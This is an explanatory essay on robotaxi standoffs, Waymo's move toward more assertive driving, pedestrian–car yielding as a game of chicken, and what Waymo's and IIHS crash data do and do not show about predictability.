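The known facts about incidents in which robotaxis blocked one another don't support comparing them to the failures in the cross-play tests, where agents from separate training runs couldn't work together, although the incidents look similar on video.

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. A Waymo employee eventually came. If the two cars did collide, they may have stopped moving because of the collision rather than because each was waiting for the other to go first.

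A video from Miami Beach seems to show two driverless cars failing to work out which should go first. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos sitting motionless at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them. After some seconds, one turns right and people cheer. The video lasts only 21 seconds, and neither its date nor the cause of the standoff is clear.

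All five cars in these two incidents belonged to Waymo, so the closest comparison is self-play. Copies of the same system can still get stuck, because if two cars both wait whenever the other might go, neither moves. A company can fix this by giving its cars a shared way to break ties, but that wouldn't help with another company's cars.

In November 2026, two robotaxis from different companies, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, stopped nose to nose in Austin, with a second Waymo close behind the Cybercab. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a passenger in the Cybercab said the first Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane.

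If the passenger is right, the trouble began with an ordinary driving error. A human driver in the Cybercab's place would also have found a car in the way, though they might have waved or reversed to sort things out. The incident doesn't show that the two companies' systems followed incompatible conventions.

### From timid to assertive

A car that always waits when in doubt is safe in most encounters, but it can hold up everyone behind it. Waymo's cars had a reputation for this caution. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would let the other driver go first. In 2025, the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", its product director Chris Ludwick said in an interview for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that the change was necessary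 for the service to grow in San Francisco.

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck parked in the lane. Traffic rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would cross the line if necessary to get around the truck, and Ludwick said that Waymos now did too. One regular passenger told Bindley that she had once waited several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car, but that she now found the cars as capable as an Uber driver.

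The cars may not do this consistently. A year later, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of the incident and explains that the van was apparently parked in a traffic lane and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. There may have been a good reason to wait that the video doesn't show. But a driver at the back of the line who had heard Ludwick's example would have expected the cars to go around the van.

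The evidence for rolling stops is much weaker. In a rolling stop, a driver slows down at a stop sign without stopping completely, which is illegal but common in California. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo doing this. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. The evidence for another violation is better. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over.

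More assertive driving may bring Waymos closer to local custom, but the change can surprise people. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it, which took him "off guard" because he was used to more careful cars. Human drivers change their habits gradually and one at a time, whereas a software update can change thousands of cars within a short period, with no warning to people who have learned the old behaviour.

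### Judging a car by what people expect

Waymo has proposed a way of deciding which customs its cars should follow. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* defines good driving as driving that matches society's expectations, including those about custom and courtesy as well as safety. It distinguishes three kinds of expectation:

- **Normative:** what people believe drivers ought to do.
- **Empirical:** what people think drivers will do, based on past behaviour.
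- **Furtherance:** what drivers could do to make the roads work better for everyone.

Waymo gives the example of drunk driving. People expect some drivers to be drunk, but they believe drivers should be sober, and sober driving would also save lives. A good driver should therefore be sober, even if others are not.

This is an easy case, because nobody relies on other drivers being drunk. Rolling stops are a harder case, because the law requires a full stop, but a driver following another car through a quiet neighbourhood may expect it to roll through. The resident who told Bindley about the rolling stop does them herself when she thinks it's safe. She said she didn't want to get stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust one to judge when rolling through would be safe.

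Predictability depends mostly on empirical expectations, because people plan around what they think a car will do. Waymo instead bases its definition of good driving on normative expectations, which are about what a car should do. The two usually agree, and where they don't, a company has good reason to prefer the law to a dangerous habit. But a car may then surprise other drivers by driving properly, at least until they learn to expect this.

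The framework is a way of evaluating cars, so it isn't evidence that Waymo's cars meet people's expectations.

### Taking advantage of a car that will yield

People who know that a car will yield can go first. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a TikTok user in Austin who says she does this at stop signs, even when a Waymo has arrived before her, because she knows it will stop. It also includes comments from other residents who think that Waymos have become more aggressive. These are anecdotes from social media, so they don't show how common either experience is. If those residents are right, her habit is becoming riskier.

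Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, analysed the same problem for pedestrians. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his analysis as a game of chicken at a crosswalk. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and both want to avoid a collision. As in the left-or-right driving game, they can match in two ways: the pedestrian goes and the driver waits, or the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. Unlike in that game, each side prefers a different one.

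Some invented numbers show why certainty matters so much. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing if the car yields and loses 999 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. Let *q* be the pedestrian's confidence that the car will yield. Crossing is better than waiting only if

*q* − 999(1 − *q*) > 0,

which works out to *q* > 0.999. Few pedestrians could be that sure of a human driver, who might be looking at a phone. They could be that sure of a car if they knew its makers had programmed it never to hit anyone who stepped in front of it.

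Local custom normally settles who goes first. Where pedestrians usually wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, which makes crossing more dangerous and gives pedestrians another reason to wait. A car that always yields removes this danger, so the custom loses its hold. Millard-Ball describes three possible results:

- **Pedestrian supremacy:** people cross wherever they like, and cars become too slow to be useful in city centres.
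- **Regulatory response:** governments use fines and fences to keep pedestrians out of the road.
- **Human drivers:** people keep driving themselves because pedestrians are still wary of a human driver, which makes the trip faster.

Being predictable can be a disadvantage. In a pure coordination game, both sides gain when one can forecast the other, but in a game of chicken, a driver whom everyone expects to yield will usually have to wait. A driverless car that is expected to yield may still be an excellent partner for the pedestrian, though its passengers and the drivers behind it lose time.

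It also depends on the cars always yielding, which Scientific American treats as almost certain. A car designed not to hit pedestrians can still give them reason to wait, for example by moving off promptly when it has the right of way. Waymo's more assertive driving may already have made some people less sure that its cars will wait, although Ludwick said the change was meant to avoid disrupting traffic.

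### What the crash records show

If driverless cars often surprised the people around them, some of those surprises would probably end in crashes. Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, whoever was at fault. It compares this with its estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the main types of crash in which someone reported an injury.

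| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Side to side between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The junction figure is especially relevant because two drivers can crash at a junction when each thinks it's their turn. Any misunderstandings Waymo's cars have there very rarely end in an injury.

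Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end crashes as would be expected from human drivers. Other kinds of crash have fallen even more. This is the main reason rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The high share doesn't show that Waymos brake unpredictably and other drivers run into them.

The table also doesn't show which vehicle hit which. The best source for that is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, since human drivers rarely report tiny bumps. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, or all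 three discussed it.

Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is better evidence of predictability, because a following driver has to anticipate when the car ahead will brake. If Waymos often braked unexpectedly, they would probably be hit from behind more often than other cars.

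Other explanations are possible. Drivers may recognise a Waymo and leave more room, because they know its habits or because they don't trust it. The car may also brake earlier or more gently than people do, which would give a surprised driver time to react.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall than human drivers, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The overall comparison is based on only 64 Waymo crashes.

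Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its recent trouble. Waymo adjusts the human injury figures upwards for crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

### Why few crashes don't prove predictability

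A car that predicts people well can avoid crashes even if people often misjudge what it will do. When the driver in Austin cuts in front of a Waymo at a stop sign, the car stops and they don't crash. The car would also have stopped if she had cut in because she misread what it was about to do. Neither encounter would be counted in crash statistics.

They also leave out most of the incidents in this section. A car that stalls at a dark junction, or waits in a line of 23 Waymos behind a van, has not crashed, but other drivers couldn't count on it to go. Caution can improve the crash record while making the car harder to deal with, because a stationary car rarely injures anyone.

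A better measure would count hesitations and misunderstandings per million miles, as crashes are counted now. It might record how often a Waymo had the right of way and failed to go, or how often another driver started moving and had to brake because the Waymo moved too. Waymo's sensors must capture many of these encounters, but the company's public safety figures cover only crashes.

### Other companies and other cities

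Other companies' cars are hard to compare with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators release few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to. Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October 2026, according to Alvarez, so it is becoming more common for cars from both companies to share streets. Comparable records from both would let researchers test whether independently built cars have more trouble with each other than with copies of themselves.

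Waymo's published figures come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, so they can't show how its cars would manage in London or Tokyo, where traffic keeps left. Keeping to the correct side of the road is probably the easy part, since a map can specify it, and the simulated driver that moved from Boston to Singapore learned to keep left without any local recordings. Yielding customs are harder to put on a map. Waymo also plans to launch in Toronto and Madrid, where cars keep right as they do in America, but drivers there may interpret a pause at a junction differently from drivers in San Francisco.
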